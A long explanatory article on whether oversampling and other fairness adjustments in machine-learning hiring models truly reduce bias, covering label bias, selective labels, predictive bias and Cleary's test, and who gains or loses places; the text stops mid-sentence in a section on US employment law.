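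The same results have supported opposite advice. In the 2023 paper, Hickman and colleagues write that the decreases in accuracy limit the practical value of oversampling. In their 2024 review, they recommend it for reducing and reversing group differences, because it needs no new data, works with any kind of model and "has only small effects on model accuracy". The two positions are compatible because both the benefit and the loss of accuracy are small. But the review describes only the loss of accuracy as small, so an employer who reads it alone could easily expect a larger benefit than oversampling produced in these models.

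### One employer and 2,501 applicants

The results come from one employer in one industry, and the researchers examined only race and ethnicity. Women made up 71.9% of the applicants, but the study has no impact ratios by gender. Oversampling could have quite different effects in an applicant pool with a different starting gap, or with predictors more closely tied to race, as the contrast between the survey and interview models suggests.

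The models also had limited information. Hickman and colleagues point out that many employers could add work history or cognitive tests. The best model disagreed with the employer on 29% of applicants, and recruiters may have relied on information the models never received, such as résumés. The researchers suspect that oversampling has less effect on more accurate models. If so, employers with better models would see even smaller gains than those found here.

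They also call the sample small, since hiring models in practice may learn from tens of thousands of applicants. A later paper, *Machine Learning Research Requires Smaller Sample Sizes than Previously Thought* (Hickman, Liff and colleagues, 2024), reports an experiment on automatically scored interviews. For most of the qualities the researchers tried to score, validity and reliability rose little once the training data had at least 500 people. The hiring study trained each model on about 1,670. The comparison is imperfect, because the interview models scored characteristics of the interviewee, while the hiring models imitated a pass-or-fail decision. Two of the four interview researchers also work for HireVue, a company that develops hiring assessments. Still, the experiment suggests that more applicants of the same kind would not have made the hiring models much more accurate.

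Better text processing might have changed the results. The six methods date from 2019 or earlier, and the models used DistilBERT's output as a fixed set of numbers, without training it further on interviews. Researchers and employers now also use large language models to score answers with few or no training examples, and oversampling can't be used when there are none. Hickman and colleagues expected in 2024 that many employers would keep training their own models, partly because they can adjust those models to make them fairer. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with a stronger text model.

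## What lost accuracy means when the labels are past decisions

Recruiters make mistakes, so a model that agrees less often with their past decisions may be choosing worse applicants or repeating fewer of the recruiters' errors. Measured accuracy falls in both cases, so the drop alone doesn't show which has happened.

Suppose that Model A agrees with the employer on 700 of 1,000 past applicants. Those 700 include 40 minority applicants whom the employer rejected and Model A rejects too. Model B makes the same decisions except that it passes the 40, which lowers its accuracy by four points. Whether that makes it worse depends on whether the 40 could do the job (the employer's other decisions are all correct in this example):

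| | Agreement with past decisions | Correct decisions if the 40 were qualified | Correct decisions if they were not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, which rejects the 40 | 70% | 66% | 70% |
| Model B, which passes them | 66% | 70% | 66% |

Model B also passes 40 more people than Model A, which an employer with a fixed number of places cannot do. If Model B makes room by dropping 40 qualified applicants whom the employer had passed, its agreement with past decisions falls to 62%. If the 40 added applicants are also qualified, Model B's decisions are still correct as often as Model A's, because it has only replaced 40 qualified people with 40 others.

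The last column also describes labels that accurately record performance, such as whether each person met a sales target in the first six months. With such labels, lower accuracy means lower validity, which is the correlation between decision and performance. When about half of applicants pass and about half of the labels are passes, that correlation is roughly twice the accuracy minus one. The accuracy of the best model in the hiring study fell from 0.706 to 0.679 at a training impact ratio of 1.4, so if its labels had measured performance, its validity would have dropped from about 0.41 to 0.36. About 67 of every 100 people selected would have done well, down from 70, compared with 49 if people were chosen at random.

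Many real labels probably lie between these cases, because an employer can be inconsistent without being biased. Suppose 80% of the applicants an employer passes would do the job well, as would 40% of those it fails. A model that replaces 14 typical passed applicants with 14 typical failed ones matches 28 fewer labels but selects only five or six fewer good workers. Hickman and colleagues write that validity and predictive bias, a difference between groups in how scores relate to outcomes, matter more than reproducing past decisions.

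### Biased labels and what resampling can repair

Label bias is a systematic error in recorded outcomes that depends on the applicant's group. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) use a simple model in which a biased hiring manager records each qualified member of one group as a fail with some fixed probability. If 100 minority applicants are qualified and the probability is 0.4, the manager wrongly fails about 40 of them, as in the example above.

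Oversampling adds passes to the group that lost them, but no single weight corrects this kind of error. Suppose some minority applicants have a true 0.5 chance of being qualified, but the manager passes only 0.3 of them. Their recorded odds are 0.43 instead of 1, and correcting them requires a weight of 2.33 on the passes. The right weight is 1.83 for applicants with a true chance of 0.2 and 4.33 for those with a true chance of 0.8. A developer who used 2.33 throughout would rate these two groups at 0.24 and 0.68, so the stronger minority applicants would still rank below majority applicants with a true chance of 0.7. These figures assume that the model has group membership as an input, and a model without it would correct the error even less.

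Other assumptions about the error give a more favourable result. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that the person assigning labels is biased but otherwise tries to be accurate. Under their mathematical version of that assumption, training on suitably weighted examples is equivalent to training on the true labels. An employer rarely knows which assumption fits its recruiters. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, uses a formal model of résumé screening in which an algorithm can remove the bias in past decisions only if those decisions were noisy enough. The noise matters because past decisions provide evidence of how applicants from the disfavoured group perform only if recruiters sometimes pass them.

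*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments that flipped varying shares of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. This affected fairness considerably more than shrinking the group did, mainly because the models then missed more of its qualified members.

Researchers can measure the effect on accuracy when they have both a biased label and a better one for the same people. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Wick and colleagues added bias to a clean data set. When they scored the models on the clean data, fairness and predictive performance rose together. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) reports the same result for real records of 856 students, using models trained on people's guesses about how each student would do at school. Fairness methods, including over- and undersampling, lowered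 accuracy measured against the guesses but raised it measured against the students' actual results. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the guesses did worse on the actual results. The data set is small and unrelated to hiring, but it shows that whether fairness methods raise or lower accuracy can depend on the label used to measure it.

### A test with fictitious résumés

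Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, studied the question in a setting closer to hiring. They used an audit study, an experiment that sends employers fictitious applications with randomly assigned traits. Neumark, Burn and Button (2019), in *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?*, had sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 openings in retail sales, administration, cleaning and security in 11 US cities. The applicants had comparable skills and were aged 29 to 31, 49 to 51 or 64 to 66. Employers called back the middle group 18% less often than the youngest group, and the oldest group 35% less often.

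Sariola and colleagues merged the two older groups. Employers had called back 19% of the younger applicants and 14% of the older ones, an impact ratio of 0.75, close to the 0.77 for Black applicants in the service-industry pool. Because the experimenters had made the résumés comparable, Sariola and colleagues treated the whole gap as label bias.

They resampled by randomly deleting older applicants without a callback from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. Over the whole data set, this would delete about 6,300 of the 21,945 older applicants without a callback, which changes the group's ratio of callbacks to non-callbacks as much as counting each older applicant with a callback 1.41 times. They did not test duplicating applicants, adding synthetic ones or weighting records.

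The researchers trained a random forest of 50 trees and a neural network with three hidden layers, using five-fold cross-validation. Each model selected the 16% of test applicants with the highest predicted probabilities, to match the overall callback rate. Accuracy was 77.6% for the random forest and 78.3% for the network, which the researchers consider in line with other work on fairness, but rejecting every applicant would have been 84% accurate. The AUROCs on the unaltered data were 0.576 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance, so both models were weak.

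The researchers measured fairness by subtracting the older group's false positive rate from the younger group's. The false positive rate is the share of applicants without a callback whom the model selects, so a positive gap means that the model selects younger applicants without a callback at a higher rate than older ones.

This measure is sensitive to label errors because it relies on the employer's past decisions to identify who was undeserving. In the researchers' illustration, a model selects 30 of 100 younger applicants the employer rejected and 20 of 100 older ones, a gap of 0.10. But 20 other younger applicants got callbacks only because of their age, and the model selects 15 of them. Of the 100 rejected older applicants, 20 were rejected because of their age, and the model selects 15 of those. With corrected labels, the model selects 45 of 120 undeserving younger applicants and 5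 of 80 undeserving older ones, a gap of 0.31.

The random forest's results followed the same pattern:

| Training data | Labels used for testing | Gap | Gap when the researchers doubled the discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled to equal callback rates | Employers' decisions | −0.031 | −0.038 |
| Resampled to equal callback rates | Corrected | 0.042 | 0.133 |
| Corrected | Corrected | 0.017 | 0.049 |

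The resampled model slightly favoured older applicants when measured against the employers' decisions, reversing the original gap of 0.038, but still favoured younger applicants when measured against the corrected labels. The neural network's corrected gap was 0.095, which the paper's abstract reports as a disparity of "≈ 10%". The gap is a difference of 9.5 percentage points between false positive rates, not a 10% difference in hiring.

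### How the correction works

Sariola and colleagues corrected labels by estimating each résumé's individual treatment effect, which is how much its chance of a callback would change if only the applicant's age were different.

1. Fit a random forest that predicts callbacks from the résumé and the age group.
2. Run each résumé through it twice, once marked as younger and once as older. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect of age.
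3. Take the younger applicant with a callback for whom the estimate is largest, and change the label to "no callback". Give a callback to one older applicant who had none.
4. Repeat until the two groups' callback rates are equal.

On the full data set this takes about 408 changes in each direction, only about 2% of the labels, and leaves both groups at 15.6%. Random deletion also equalises the rates, but most of the qualified older applicants whom employers turned down stay in the data, marked as failures.

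Correcting the training labels as well as the test labels cut the random forest's gap by 60%, from 0.042 to 0.017, and lowered its AUROC by about one point. When the researchers doubled the discrimination in the data by removing older applicants with callbacks, AUROC fell by about 2.1 points.

The evidence that resampling can look fairer than it is seems sound, but the exact figures are less reliable. The researchers report no corrected gap for a model trained on the original data, and the original gap of 0.038 can't be compared with 0.042 because it uses the employers' labels. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether resampling reduced discrimination or by how much. The low gap of 0.017 also comes from test labels repaired by the same procedure, which favors a model trained on repaired labels.

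The jump is also oddly large. The random forest's gap moved by 0.073, but changing 408 labels each way could move it by at most about 0.055, even if the model had selected every person concerned, so something else probably contributed. The published algorithm also gives callbacks to the older applicants with the *smallest* estimated effect, although the people most harmed by their age would have the largest. That may be only a slip in the write-up, which others can check against the researchers' published code.

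### Race and real applicant pools

The logic of the finding does not depend on age. If recruiters wrongly reject qualified Black applicants, a developer who equalises pass rates and then compares error rates on the recruiters' own decisions can be misled in the same way. However, the numbers and the correction may not carry over from age to race.

Sariola and colleagues could use equal callback rates as the target for the correction only because the experimenters had made the résumés comparable. Even then the target is debatable, because in an earlier version of their paper, Neumark and colleagues report robust evidence of discrimination against older women but considerably less against men once they correct for biases in this type of experiment. In the service-industry pool, nobody knows how much of the gap in pass rates was error, and relabelling until the rates matched would assume that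 all of it was.

The models also had more information about race than a lawful US hiring model would have. The predictors in the 2025 preprint by Sariola and colleagues include the applicant's age group, so the random forest could treat two identical résumés differently. A model without a race column would have to do so through other predictors, which would probably weaken both the bias and the correction.

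Biased labels cannot have created a false improvement in the model impact ratios, the main result that Hickman and colleagues report, because an impact ratio does not use the test applicants' labels. Favier and colleagues prove that when only the labels are biased, a model's gap in selection rates is the same whether researchers measure it on biased or unbiased data. Biased labels can still distort the accuracy figures in the hiring study.

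Favier and colleagues also show that this guarantee fails under selection bias, where the people in the data differ from those the employer will meet. Sariola and colleagues tested a version of this by dropping résumés until 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones listed Spanish, a skill that employers favoured. The resampled neural network then had a gap of −0.11 on the employers' labels and 0.27 on the corrected ones. Real applicant pools are not balanced by design, and skills often differ between groups. Part of the gap in pass rates may then reflect skills and part of it prejudice, and résumés alone are not enough to separate the two.

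### The missing outcomes of rejected applicants

Performance data for every applicant would show whether lower accuracy means worse hiring, but employers have these data only for the people they hired. This is called the selective labels problem. The Fortune 500 firm studied in *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) rejected 95% of applicants at résumé review, and about 90% of its interviews did not lead to a hire. Of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the study's training data, only 296 had performance ratings.

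A common shortcut is to record everyone the firm did not interview as a failure. This lets a developer train on all applicants, but it requires assuming that every rejection was correct, which is in doubt.

Training only on people who were hired also distorts a model, which can then overrate or underrate a group. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) describes a manager who demands more of Black applicants than of White ones. The few Black applicants hired are unusually strong, so a model trained on their productivity will overrate Black applicants in general. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes the opposite result. Interviewers see things that no data set records, and in the paper's example, a model trained only on the women who got the job underrates women relative to men.

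Li and colleagues used three ways around the missing outcomes, with being hired as their measure of quality:

- They compared people within the interviewed group, whose outcomes they could see. This says nothing about applicants whom recruiters screened out for good reason.
- They let interviewed applicants stand in for similar ones who got no interview. Someone with a one-in-twenty chance of an interview would count twenty times. The method assumes that recruiters saw nothing relevant that the data lack. That is plausible for résumé screening, where recruiters never meet the applicant, and much less so after an interview.
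- They used the fact that the firm assigned applicants to screeners at random. A lenient screener (at the 75th percentile) passed 50% more people than a strict one (at the 25th). If screeners could spot quality, the people who got past strict ones should have done better later, and they did not.

In all three comparisons, recruiters' judgement was a poor guide to who would be hired. Among interviewed applicants, those whom recruiters were most likely to favour were no more likely to be hired. Where a model of the recruiters' preferences disagreed with a model trained on hiring outcomes, the firm hired 5 to 8% of the applicants the first model favoured and 17 to 20% of those the second favoured. In a firm like that, a fall in agreement with the recruiters would hardly matter. However, people in the firm also decide who is hired, so hiring outcomes are closer to job performance than recruiters'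 choices are, but they don't measure it directly.

Another way to fill the gap is to track applicants after they leave the process. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment, tracked applicants' later jobs and found that an AI assessment predicted employment success substantially better than human recruiters did. The drawback is that other employers' prejudices affect who finds work. Without outcome data from some source, even a large study can show little about applicants' quality. For example, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examines a screening vendor's recommendations but cannot show whether people whom the vendor's algorithms repeatedly rejected would have done well.

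### What an employer can collect

An employer that has hired enough people can start with performance measures that depend little on a manager's opinion. Koenig and colleagues (2023), in *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection*, note that developers can train models to predict productivity and turnover. Supervisors' ratings are easier to get but may carry the same biases as the recruiters' decisions. Both kinds of measure cover only the people the employer hired, so it needs one of the methods above to draw conclusions about applicants it did not hire.

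Fresh ratings avoid that limit because raters can score rejected applicants too. In the service-industry pool, several trained raters could score everyone's interview transcripts against a fixed guide without knowing who had passed. Averaging their scores reduces the effect of individual inconsistency. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.5, the average of two raters has a reliability of 0.67 and the average of four has 0.80. Averaging does not remove a prejudice that all the raters share, and interview scores still only predict job performance. But if blind raters score rejected Black applicants well above rejected White ones, the old labels were probably biased.

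*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tests a way of combining human decisions with outcomes that are known only for people who were screened in, as with calls to a child-maltreatment hotline. In its simulations, models trained on the combined labels performed best in every case except the one where the method is expected to fail. No one has tried this method on the hiring data.

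The clearest test for prejudice is an experiment in which an employer shows recruiters the same transcript under different, randomly chosen names and compares pass rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as wide as the one between White and Black applicants in the service-industry pool (60% against 46%), the employer would need about 200 decisions for each group of names. For the callback gap in the résumé study (19% against 14%), it would need nearly 1,000 per group. To test applicant quality, the employer can send a random sample of applicants below the cut-off to the next stage and record how they do. This requires extra interviews and may lead to some poor hires, but it is the only method here that directly measures the performance of applicants who would otherwise be rejected.

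## Who is newly selected and who is newly rejected

An impact ratio shows how many places each group gains or loses, but not which people gain or lose them. In the oversampling study by Hickman and colleagues, the best model selected 272 non-White applicants per 1,000 when trained on the original data and 289 at a training impact ratio of 1.4. A net gain of 17 can come from very different sets of decisions:

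| | Non-White newly selected | Non-White newly rejected | White newly selected | White newly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 17 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Model Y | 57 | 40 | 20 | 37 |

Both models select 289 non-White and 211 White applicants, so both have an impact ratio of 0.79. They also agree with the employer equally often if each loses the same number of people whom the employer had passed, say 14. But Model Y rejects 40 non-White applicants whom the original model would have selected, while Model X rejects none. The published tables give only net totals, so they don't show which of the two the real models resemble.

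In other fields, bias-reduction methods overlap little in whose decisions they change. Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, used five data sets on subjects such as income, credit and reoffending. They compared a model trained only for accuracy with models from five bias-reduction methods, which were tuned to similar accuracy and similar gaps in pass rates. Of the people whose decision was changed by at least one method, fewer than 9% had it changed by all five.

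Retraining the same method also changed who was affected. One method that adds a fairness constraint during training changed 18.9% of decisions on the Adult census data in an average run, but only 0.06% of decisions changed in all ten runs. Using a separate cut-off for each group changed 8.6% of decisions in an average run and the same 8.5% in all ten. None of the five methods was oversampling, and the models could use group membership, so these figures don't measure the effects of oversampling. But oversampling also relies on random draws, which is a reason to check whether retraining changes who it affects.

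### Predictive bias and Cleary's test

Personnel psychologists judge the fairness of a score mainly by predictive bias, a systematic difference between groups in how scores relate to the outcome they predict. A group can score lower on average without predictive bias if its members perform as well as others with the same score.

The standard test is a set of regressions that dates from 1968 and bears the name of its inventor, Cleary. It needs a score, a performance measure and a group code (0 for the majority, 1 for the minority) for each person:

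1. Fit one line to everyone: performance = a₀ + a₁ × score.
2. Fit a second equation that lets the groups differ: performance = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × group + b₃ × score × group.
3. Check b₂ and b₃. If b₂ differs from zero, the two groups' lines have different heights. If b₃ differs from zero, they have different slopes.
4. Compare how much of the variation in performance the two equations explain. The increase, written ΔR², measures the size of the bias.
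5. Fit a third equation without the product term: performance = c₀ + c₁ × score + c₂ × group. If c₂ is negative, a common line overpredicts the minority's performance, and if it is positive, a common line underpredicts it.

Suppose performance is rated from 1 to 5 and the third equation is 2 + 0.02 × score − 0.2 × group. A White employee with a score of 60 has an expected rating of 3.2, and a Black employee with the same score has an expected rating of 3.0. If the groups are the same size and have similar scores, a single line predicts about 3.1 for both, which is too high for the Black employee. If the group coefficient c₂ were +0.2, Black employees would perform better than the single line predicts, and an employer selecting by score would reject some Black applicants in favor of White applicants who would perform worse.

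With ordinary selection tests, the regression lines for minority and majority applicants differ in height more often than in slope, and the tests usually overpredict minority performance. This tends to help minority applicants as a group, so it is less obvious how it could harm any of them.

### The best trade-off for a model that cannot see race

Zhang and colleagues worked out what a hiring model has to do to get the highest expected performance for a given impact ratio when it can use race in training but not in scoring. They proved that the best such model ranks applicants by

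score(x) = E(performance | x) + λ × P(minority | x)

where x stands for the applicant's predictor values. The first term is the performance to expect from someone with those values. The second is the probability that such a person belongs to the minority, multiplied by a constant λ that is zero or more. Every value of λ gives a best trade-off at some impact ratio, and every required impact ratio has a λ that achieves it.

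When the number of places is fixed, the impact ratio depends only on how many go to minority applicants, so requiring a given ratio means selecting at least a certain number of them. Minority status is not an input to the model, so each selected applicant with features x adds P(minority | x) to the expected number of minority applicants selected. λ is the expected performance the employer gives up to select one more minority applicant.

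The example below has 500 White applicants, 500 Black applicants and 200 places. Performance is in standard deviations above the average of the "all others" row, and people with the same answers perform equally well whatever their race:

| Answers | White | Black | Expected performance | P(minority) | Score when λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 70 | 30 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.05 |
| Type 2 | 80 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
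| Type 3 | 40 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| All others | 310 | 390 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.28 |

With λ at zero, the model selects types 1 and 2, a total of 150 White and 50 Black applicants, and the impact ratio is 0.33. With λ at 0.5, it selects types 1 and 3, a total of 110 White and 90 Black applicants, and the ratio rises to 0.82. This satisfies the four-fifths rule, and average expected performance falls only from 0.75 to 0.70.

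However, the 20 Black applicants of type 2 lose their places because most people with their answers are White. They make up 40% of the Black applicants the plain model selected, and they are stronger than the 60 Black applicants who replace them. The 40 White applicants of type 3 gain places because most people with their answers are Black.

An employer that could use race in scoring could take the 90 strongest Black applicants and the 110 strongest White ones, which gives the same impact ratio, an average expected performance of 0.73 and no newly rejected Black applicants. Separate cut-offs by race keep the order within each group, as Lipton and colleagues point out, but US law generally forbids them in hiring.

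The adjusted scores are also predictively biased, although the original predictors were not. In the example, the average bonus is 0.27 for Black applicants and 0.23 for White applicants. If two applicants have the same final score, the one with the larger bonus has lower expected performance. That is more often the Black applicant, so the scores tend to overpredict Black applicants' performance. Zhang and colleagues proved that the average bonus is always larger for the minority unless λ is zero or the predictors contain no information about race.

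A better algorithm or more data would not remove the problem, because the proof already assumes a model flexible enough to learn the ideal score from plenty of data. If the minority's average performance is lower, the strongest minority applicants tend to resemble the majority most, so they are the most likely to lose out. In one illustration with a single unbiased predictor, a λ of only 0.2 was enough to rank some applicants below others with lower expected performance.

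### Simulated applicants and one company's data

Zhang and colleagues then tested algorithms that train under a constraint on the impact ratio. They simulated White and Black applicants with five predictors (biographical data, cognitive ability, conscientiousness, integrity and a structured interview) and a job performance score. They varied the algorithm, the required impact ratio, the share of applicants selected, the amount of training data and the size of the group differences in the predictors. They ran each of the 216 combinations 20 times, for 4,320 runs.

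Cleary's test found statistically significant predictive bias in 3,871 runs (89.6%). On average, knowing an applicant's race explained a further 2.6% of the variation in performance (ΔR² = 0.026). The bias was nearly always a difference in intercept, in the direction of overprediction. The slope differed significantly in only 10.7% of runs.

The bias grew as the required impact ratio rose, which is stronger evidence that the constraint caused it than the 90% figure. That figure alone does not show causation, because ordinary tests often overpredict minority performance too. The bias was largest when the employer selected only the top tenth and required equal selection ratios, and smallest when it selected 80%. The choice of algorithm and the amount of training data made little difference, as the theorem implies.

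In one setting, the employer selected 30% of applicants and trained the model on 1,000 records. As the required impact ratio rose from 0.3 to 0.7, validity fell from 0.48 to 0.37. When the required ratio was 0.7 or higher, the constrained model rejected more than 20% of the minority applicants whom the plain model had selected.

Minority applicants as a group still gain a lot in such a case. If they are a fifth of the pool, raising the ratio from 0.3 to 0.7 more than doubles the number selected. For every 100 minority applicants the plain model chose, the constrained model would keep 80 and add 133, for a total of about 213.

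The researchers also ran the algorithms on real pre-employment test results for entry-level jobs at a Fortune 500 company. The groups' average performance differed by only 0.11 standard deviations, and predictive bias was smaller than in the simulations but still prevalent. The difference in slope was larger, with a flatter line for minority applicants, so the same rise in score meant a smaller rise in performance for them than for others. This makes the scores less useful for identifying the best minority applicants.

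### How far the result applies to oversampling

Zhang and colleagues tested algorithms with a fairness constraint built into training, but trained none of their models on oversampled data. Hickman and colleagues had no performance data and couldn't run Cleary's test, so whether oversampling causes predictive bias is still open to argument.

Both remedies reward the same answers, because giving passing minority applicants extra weight in training works as a bonus for answers like theirs. If the model's scores were unbiased beforehand and the bonus is larger on average for one group, the scores will then overpredict that group's performance.

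Oversampling probably does this on a smaller scale, because it moves the impact ratio much less. The simulated model that dropped a fifth of the minority applicants had to meet a ratio of 0.7 in data where that was hard, while parity training raised the best hiring model's ratio by only 0.03. But oversampling isn't guaranteed to find the best trade-off. The theorem describes how to reach a given ratio with the least loss of accuracy, and a model trained on copies could lose more accuracy and reshuffle more applicants to reach the same ratio.

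The closest real data are the master's admissions records that Lipton and colleagues used, with simulated bias against women. Their constraint raised the impact ratio roughly as much as oversampling at 1.4 did, and it newly rejected 43 students. Five of these were women, all with characteristics more typical of male applicants. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes how such a model favours applicants to fields that women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and penalises those in male-dominated fields such as machine learning. The adjustment would hurt a woman applying to study machine learning and give later applicants a reason to stay in fields where women are already common.

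### Misses by group

Overall accuracy can stay the same while errors move from one group to another. Ionescu and colleagues measured this in a November 2026 study of reweighing, using 3,000 simulated data sets of 10,000 people for each of six conditions. They counted misses, meaning people who had the outcome but whom the model failed to identify.

The most worrying result concerned a group that made up 20% of the people and had the outcome more often than the majority (13.5% against 10%). Reweighing raised its miss rate from 30.7% to 36.8%, or 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. These extra misses accounted for 74% of the narrowing in the gap between the two groups' miss rates, which shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points and so looked like progress by the usual measure. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, and the small group's miss rate rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points across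 all six types of model.

The condition more relevant to hiring is the one in which the small group had the outcome less often (7% against 10%), because minority applicants usually have the lower pass rate in hiring data. In that condition, the small group's miss rate fell by 11.2 points and the majority's rose by 2.0. In a data set of 10,000, about 140 people in the small group and 800 in the majority have the outcome, so these changes mean roughly 16 fewer misses in the small group and 16 more in the majority. The changes in rate differ so much only because the majority has many more people with the outcome.

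Reweighing can still do harm in hiring. Men were a little over a quarter of the applicants in the service-industry pool. If an employer with a similar pool passed men at a higher rate than women, reweighing by gender would make the model miss more of the qualified men.

Because the simulated models had a group column, reweighing could raise a whole group's scores together without changing the order within it. In a hiring model without a group column, part of the benefit goes to majority applicants whose answers resemble those of minority applicants, and minority applicants who lack those answers can be newly rejected.

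Misses in the hiring study did not follow the simulated pattern. The study does not report them, but its published averages are enough for an estimate. If the model's accuracy for a group is a, the employer passed a share b of the group and the model selects a share s, then the model correctly passes (a + b + s − 1)/2 of the group and misses the rest of b. For Black applicants and models with both kinds of predictor, a, b and s on the original data are 0.628, 0.46 and about 0.463. The model therefore correctly passes 27.6% of the group and misses 18.4%, which is 40% of the Black applicants whom the employer had passed.

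| Estimated share of employer's passes that the average model rejects | White: original data | White: 1.4 | Black: original data | Black: 1.4 | Hispanic: original data | Hispanic: 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey scores | 35% | 42% | 53% | 49% | 47% | 49% |
| Interview transcripts | 35% | 38% | 39% | 38% | 40% | 41% |
| Both | 32% | 36% | 40% | 39% | 41% | 42% |

Oversampling raised the White miss rate by three to seven points. It barely reduced the Black miss rate except in the survey models, and the Hispanic rate rose slightly. These estimates are averages over many models, so a change of a point or two means little. Still, most of the gain in selections seems not to have gone to Black and Hispanic applicants whom the employer had passed but the model had missed. With both kinds of predictor, about four in five of the additional Black applicants selected had been failed by the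 employer. Whether they were unqualified depends on how biased the employer's decisions were.

Comparing accuracy by group would not have revealed this. In the models with both kinds of predictor, accuracy fell by 2.3 points for White applicants, 1.6 for Black applicants and 2.0 for Hispanic applicants, so the loss looks evenly shared.

### When both groups lose

An employer that passes everyone above a set score, instead of filling a fixed number of places, can end up passing fewer people from both groups. Suppose it passes 600 of 1,000 majority applicants and 400 of 1,000 minority applicants. An adjustment then lowers the scores of people with majority-like answers, and 130 majority applicants and 20 minority applicants fall below the cut-off. The pass rates drop to 47% and 38%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.81, although no minority applicant has newly passed.

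Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, proved that this can happen even with the most accurate rule for a given limit on the gap. If the rule can use group membership, it never lowers the disadvantaged group's selection rate. If it can't, the effect depends on the data, and both groups' rates can rise or fall together. The result depends on what they call masked candidates, people whose characteristics look more like those of the other group. The 20 rejected minority applicants in the example are masked. Critics call such outcomes "levelling down", the subject of *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023).

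An employer can rule this out by comparing models at the same number of selections, as the hiring study did. Comparisons at different numbers of selections can mislead. In *Reranking individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) report that one bias-reduction method gave a positive decision to 0.5% of people in the Adult data and another to 39.3%, when the true share of positives was 23.9%.

### Whether equal outcomes justify the bias

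Professional testing standards do not treat a gap between groups as proof of bias. The 2024 review by Hickman and colleagues cites two, the *Standards* of three US educational and psychological associations and the *Principles* of the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology. Both reject equal outcomes as the definition of fairness, because a test may reflect real differences in qualifications between groups of applicants. Employers should respond to a gap by checking more closely for measurement and predictive bias. On this view, an adjustment that creates predictive bias to close a gap makes an unbiased test unfair.

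The opposing view is that equal outcomes are themselves a form of justice. Unequal schooling, for example, can produce real differences in qualifications, and a model that accurately reproduces those differences keeps excluding the same people. Someone who holds this view could accept some overprediction of minority performance in exchange for a fairer distribution of jobs. Zhang and colleagues ask whether to tolerate predictive bias when removing it would increase adverse impact, but they leave the question open.

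The harm from selecting someone whose score overstates their ability also depends on the stage of hiring. At an early screen, that person takes up an interview slot, and the interviewer can still turn them down. In a final decision, the employer may hire someone who then struggles in the job, which hurts both of them.

An argument for equal outcomes justifies moving places from one group to another, but it does not explain why a strong Black applicant should lose a place to a weaker Black applicant because of how typical the two applicants' answers are. Goethals and colleagues prove that if past bias left the order of a group's members unchanged, reordering them is unjustified and separate cut-offs are the best remedy. Reordering makes sense only if the bias affected some members more than others.

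That second case is plausible in hiring. If recruiters marked down Black applicants mainly for a way of speaking that few White applicants share, the original scores rank applicants who speak that way too low within their own group, and a bonus for similar answers would help the people who were underrated. If recruiters marked down all Black applicants equally, for instance because of names or photographs, the bonus would help some people within the group and harm others for no good reason. Pass rates can't distinguish the two cases, so an employer would need other evidence of how its recruiters went wrong.

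### Counts to report by group

Krco and colleagues propose five questions for any model that replaces a biased one: how many decisions changed, in which direction, what happened to the overall acceptance rate, who was affected, and whether some subgroups still face unfair treatment. Ionescu and colleagues recommend error rates by group alongside any measure of parity. For an oversampled hiring model, an employer could cover both with these counts, taken on test applicants at the same number of places before and after oversampling:

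- **Selected and rejected applicants** in each group.
- **Newly selected and newly rejected applicants**, as separate numbers. A net gain of 17 does not reveal 40 people who lost their places.
- **Misses**, the applicants whom the employer had passed and the model rejects. If the labels are job outcomes, these are people who would have done well.
- **False passes**, the applicants whom the employer had failed and the model selects.
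- **Newly rejected minority applicants whom the employer had passed.** They have the strongest complaint, because both the employer and the original model had selected them.
- **Changes between runs.** The employer can repeat the oversampling with different random seeds and count the people whose decision changes in every run and in only some runs.

The employer should report how many applicants were newly selected and newly rejected in every group, including groups whose records it did not copy. The service-industry pool had about 400 applicants from those uncopied groups, and the employer had passed roughly 45% of them, well below the White rate. Some of them could have lost places to applicants who more closely resembled those in the copied records, and the non-White average would not show these losses.

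Raw counts matter as much as rates at the top-tenth cut-off, because losing a few Hispanic applicants by chance can change the group's rates a lot. Once the employer has performance data on the people it hired, it can also report c₂ and b₃ from Cleary's test, with their margins of error, for each minority group.

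## What employment law allows and how the result is judged

An employer needs to know applicants' race or sex to resample their records and to count who gains or loses as a result. Under US law the employer may hold that information, but the limits on its use depend largely on whether the employer uses it to build a model or to score people.

### Group membership in the design and in the score

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law on discrimination at work, allows claims for disparate impact and disparate treatment. Disparate treatment means that an employer intentionally treated someone differently because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A model that uses race as a predictor would add or subtract points for it, which Hickman and colleagues classify as disparate treatment in their 2024 review. This is true even if the employer wants to help minority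 applicants.

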